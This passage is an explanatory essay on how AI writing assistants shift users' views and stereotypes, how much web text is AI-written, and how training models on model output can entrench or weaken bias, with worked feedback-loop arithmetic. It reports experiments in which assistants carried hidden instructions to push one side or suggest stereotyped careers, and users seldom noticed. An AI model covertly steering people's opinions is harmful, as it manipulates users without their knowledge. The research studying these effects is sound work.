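Whether model output changes people's minds is harder to test. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

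Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards the assistant's view, so laziness alone does not explain the effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the assistant that favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those whose own opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

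The researchers had made the slant as strong as they could and chosen a topic on which few people have entrenched views. But in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift among 2,582 people on subjects including the death penalty, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

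*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) addresses stereotypes more directly than studies of policy opinions do. In the study, 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate, who was either a man or a woman with the same biography except for the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 with neutral instructions, and some used the same model secretly instructed to suggest stereotypical careers.

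| Help with writing | Essays that recommended a job typical of the graduate's gender |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 71% |

The biased assistant mainly affected essays about women. 70% of those essays recommended a job that mostly women do, compared with 15% when the assistant was neutral. None of the students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions.

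So an assistant can pass a stereotype on to a writer who does not notice. But the assistant that did this had been instructed to stereotype, and the small difference between the neutral assistant and no assistant could easily be due to chance. People also bring their own stereotypes. In Baumler and Daumé's *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), cited by Hossain and colleagues, writers' stories stayed stereotypical even when predictive text suggested words that went against the stereotype.

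None of these experiments shows how long an effect lasts. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session, and Hossain and colleagues did not ask students to write again without the assistant.

### AI-written text in the next snapshot

Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI vary with the method. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. Bestvater and colleagues, who also used Common Crawl, put the share at 10% of English pages in July 2026. Much of the gap may be because they counted the pages that a single detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors'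 mistakes, including missed AI text.

AI's share of new text is higher. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. The company Graphite classified 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated. That share has hovered around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

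A developer's snapshot may contain more or less AI text than the web does. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most central ones, so a filter that favours well-known sites would lower the share. A snapshot that includes crawls from before 2022 will also contain less. But some developers, including Anthropic, deliberately add model-written text.

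These figures also include pages that a person wrote and a model edited. If the model only corrected the grammar, it probably added no stereotypes.

### Models that learn from models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on pictures made by the one before. With CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the group that the researchers treated as the minority disappeared from the pictures within ten generations. Each generator learns from a limited sample, which can miss members of small groups, and the next generator cannot learn what the sample missed.

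The outcome was hard to predict. With FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender, the pictures deteriorated badly but the balance between groups held. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline, and humans still wrote much more than half of the text on the web.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a small language model on stereotypes about jobs. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, then had it produce new biographies for the next round of training, and repeated this five times. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, and in the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples. They also varied whether each round continued training the latest model or restarted from an earlier one.

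The bias test gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two jobs, such as nurse and physician, for each person. The score is higher when there is a larger gap between how often the model correctly identifies the job of men and of women in the same occupation.

| Training | Biographies | After human text | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Real opening | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
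| Continued | From examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Restarted | Real opening | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Restarted | From examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

Bias ended slightly higher in one version and clearly higher in the other three, but it did not rise steadily. When the model continued training on biographies written from examples, bias rose and then fell back almost to its starting level, but by then the model was only guessing at general knowledge questions. The share of stereotypical sentences that the models preferred on CrowS-Pairs showed no clear trend. Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias can grow before a model's general ability visibly declines, as it did in the first round, when bias rose in every version and general knowledge hardly changed.

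The restarted versions are more like ordinary pretraining, in which a developer starts over with a new snapshot of the web. But they received no new human-written biographies between rounds, whereas people keep adding text to the web.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose that a model uses a stereotype 54% of the time, like the one trained on the mixture of three periods described earlier, while people writing today use it 40% of the time. If model text forms 30% of the next snapshot and fresh human text forms the rest, the rate in that snapshot is

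0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 40% = 44.2%

If a model reproduces this 44.2% rate, the next snapshot will be at 0.3 × 44.2% + 0.7 × 40% = 41.3%, and the one after that at 40.4%. Each generation keeps 30% of the previous gap, which shrinks from 14 points to 4.2, then 1.3, then 0.4. Without model text, the gap would have closed in one step, so simple mixing slows change but does not stop it.

If people's own rate keeps falling, the model's rate stays slightly above it. With a fall of 2 points per generation, the gap settles at 0.3 × 2 / 0.7, or about 0.9 points.

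A larger lasting effect requires further assumptions. One is amplification, which some current models show. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2023), Taori and Hashimoto link the growth of bias in such loops to whether a model's output behaves like a sample from its training data. The calculation above assumes that it does. Suppose instead that each model uses the stereotype a quarter more often than its snapshot does. The rate then settles at 44.8% in the snapshot and 56% in the model's text:

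- snapshot: 0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 40% = 44.8%
- model: 1.25 × 44.8% = 56%

The models now remain more stereotyped than people, but their rate of stereotyping still rises and falls with people's. If people's rate halved to 20%, the models' rate would also halve, to 28%.

To slow change in society as well, models have to change what people write on their own. The survey by Jakesch and colleagues allows a crude estimate of this effect. The share of people who thought social media was good for society rose from 35% to 45%, while 86% of the assistants' full-sentence suggestions took the intended side, so people moved about a fifth of the way towards the assistant. If all writers moved a fifth of the way towards the models' rate, and the models also amplified by a quarter, the models would settle at about 62% and people at 44% instead of 40%.

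Moving people a fifth of the way toward the model's view is a real effect, but it is too small to make the stereotype persist no matter what they would otherwise write. That would require moving them at least 71% of the way, because 1.25 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71) is about 1. Even a fifth is probably too high for everyday use, since the estimate comes from a survey taken minutes after people used an assistant that argued one side almost all the time.

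The students with the biased assistant moved much further, to a rate of 71%, close to the 74% that the assistant produced when it wrote essays by itself. But they could see its suggestions as they wrote, so their essays belong with the 30% of text that models helped to write. The calculation requires knowing what they would write alone the following week.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that a loop of this kind can entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements. In every round, the AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which the users then combine with their own measurements. The users treat the announcement as independent evidence although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they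 count the same evidence repeatedly.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, and users would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

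The proof applies to a fixed quantity with a correct value, and norms are neither fixed nor measurable in that way. The overconfidence may occur with norms too. A group that has counted its old evidence many times will respond slowly to new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano played people with opinions on four topics, including population decline. Another copy summarized all their opinions for them, and they then revised their views. After 200 rounds, opinions on each topic had converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of one language model that are told to trust an authority. Real people have other sources of information, and the simulation did not retrain any model.

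The third piece of evidence is an analysis of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. It measured how varied the ideas in the users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. If models feed users' ideas back to them, variety should fall, and it should fall faster with each new version.

Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant.

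Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why variety dropped. It is even weaker evidence for value-lock, because people can raise a narrower range of subjects and still hold up-to-date views on them. The analysis also did not measure stereotypes.

### How models could speed up change

The same loop can also weaken a stereotype. If post-training lowers a model's rate of stereotyped output to 30% while the rate in human writing is 40%, the next snapshot will be at 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 40% = 37%, below the human rate. The model's influence on writers would then move them away from the stereotype too.

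Models often meet this condition when someone asks them about a group directly. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant explicit bias in only one of 12 cases. But when it played people from different social groups and decided how they would act, its decisions differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12. A model like this could spread newer norms through its direct answers and older stereotypes through its stories. Much of the AI text on the web probably doesn't answer questions about social groups, so the stories may matter more for the next training snapshot.

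Stereotyping can also fall because the output is skewed in a different way. The neutral assistant that Hossain and colleagues tested seemed to reduce stereotyping slightly compared with no assistant, but 60% of the essays about women written with it recommended jobs that mostly men do, nearly the same share as for men. This removes the link between gender and career by making men's jobs the default for everyone.

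Developers could use the loop to make models fairer. Wyllie and colleagues selected training examples so that each group appeared about equally often with each label. This was a simple version of "algorithmic reparation", the use of models to redress past discrimination. It made several of their chains fairer, but it did not help the FairFace classifiers, because the generator that made their training pictures produced too few usable faces of most races.

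Model output can preserve accepting views as readily as prejudiced ones. If models kept reflecting the answers Americans gave Gallup in 2022, their text would help keep a more accepting view of same-sex marriage in circulation after public support had fallen.
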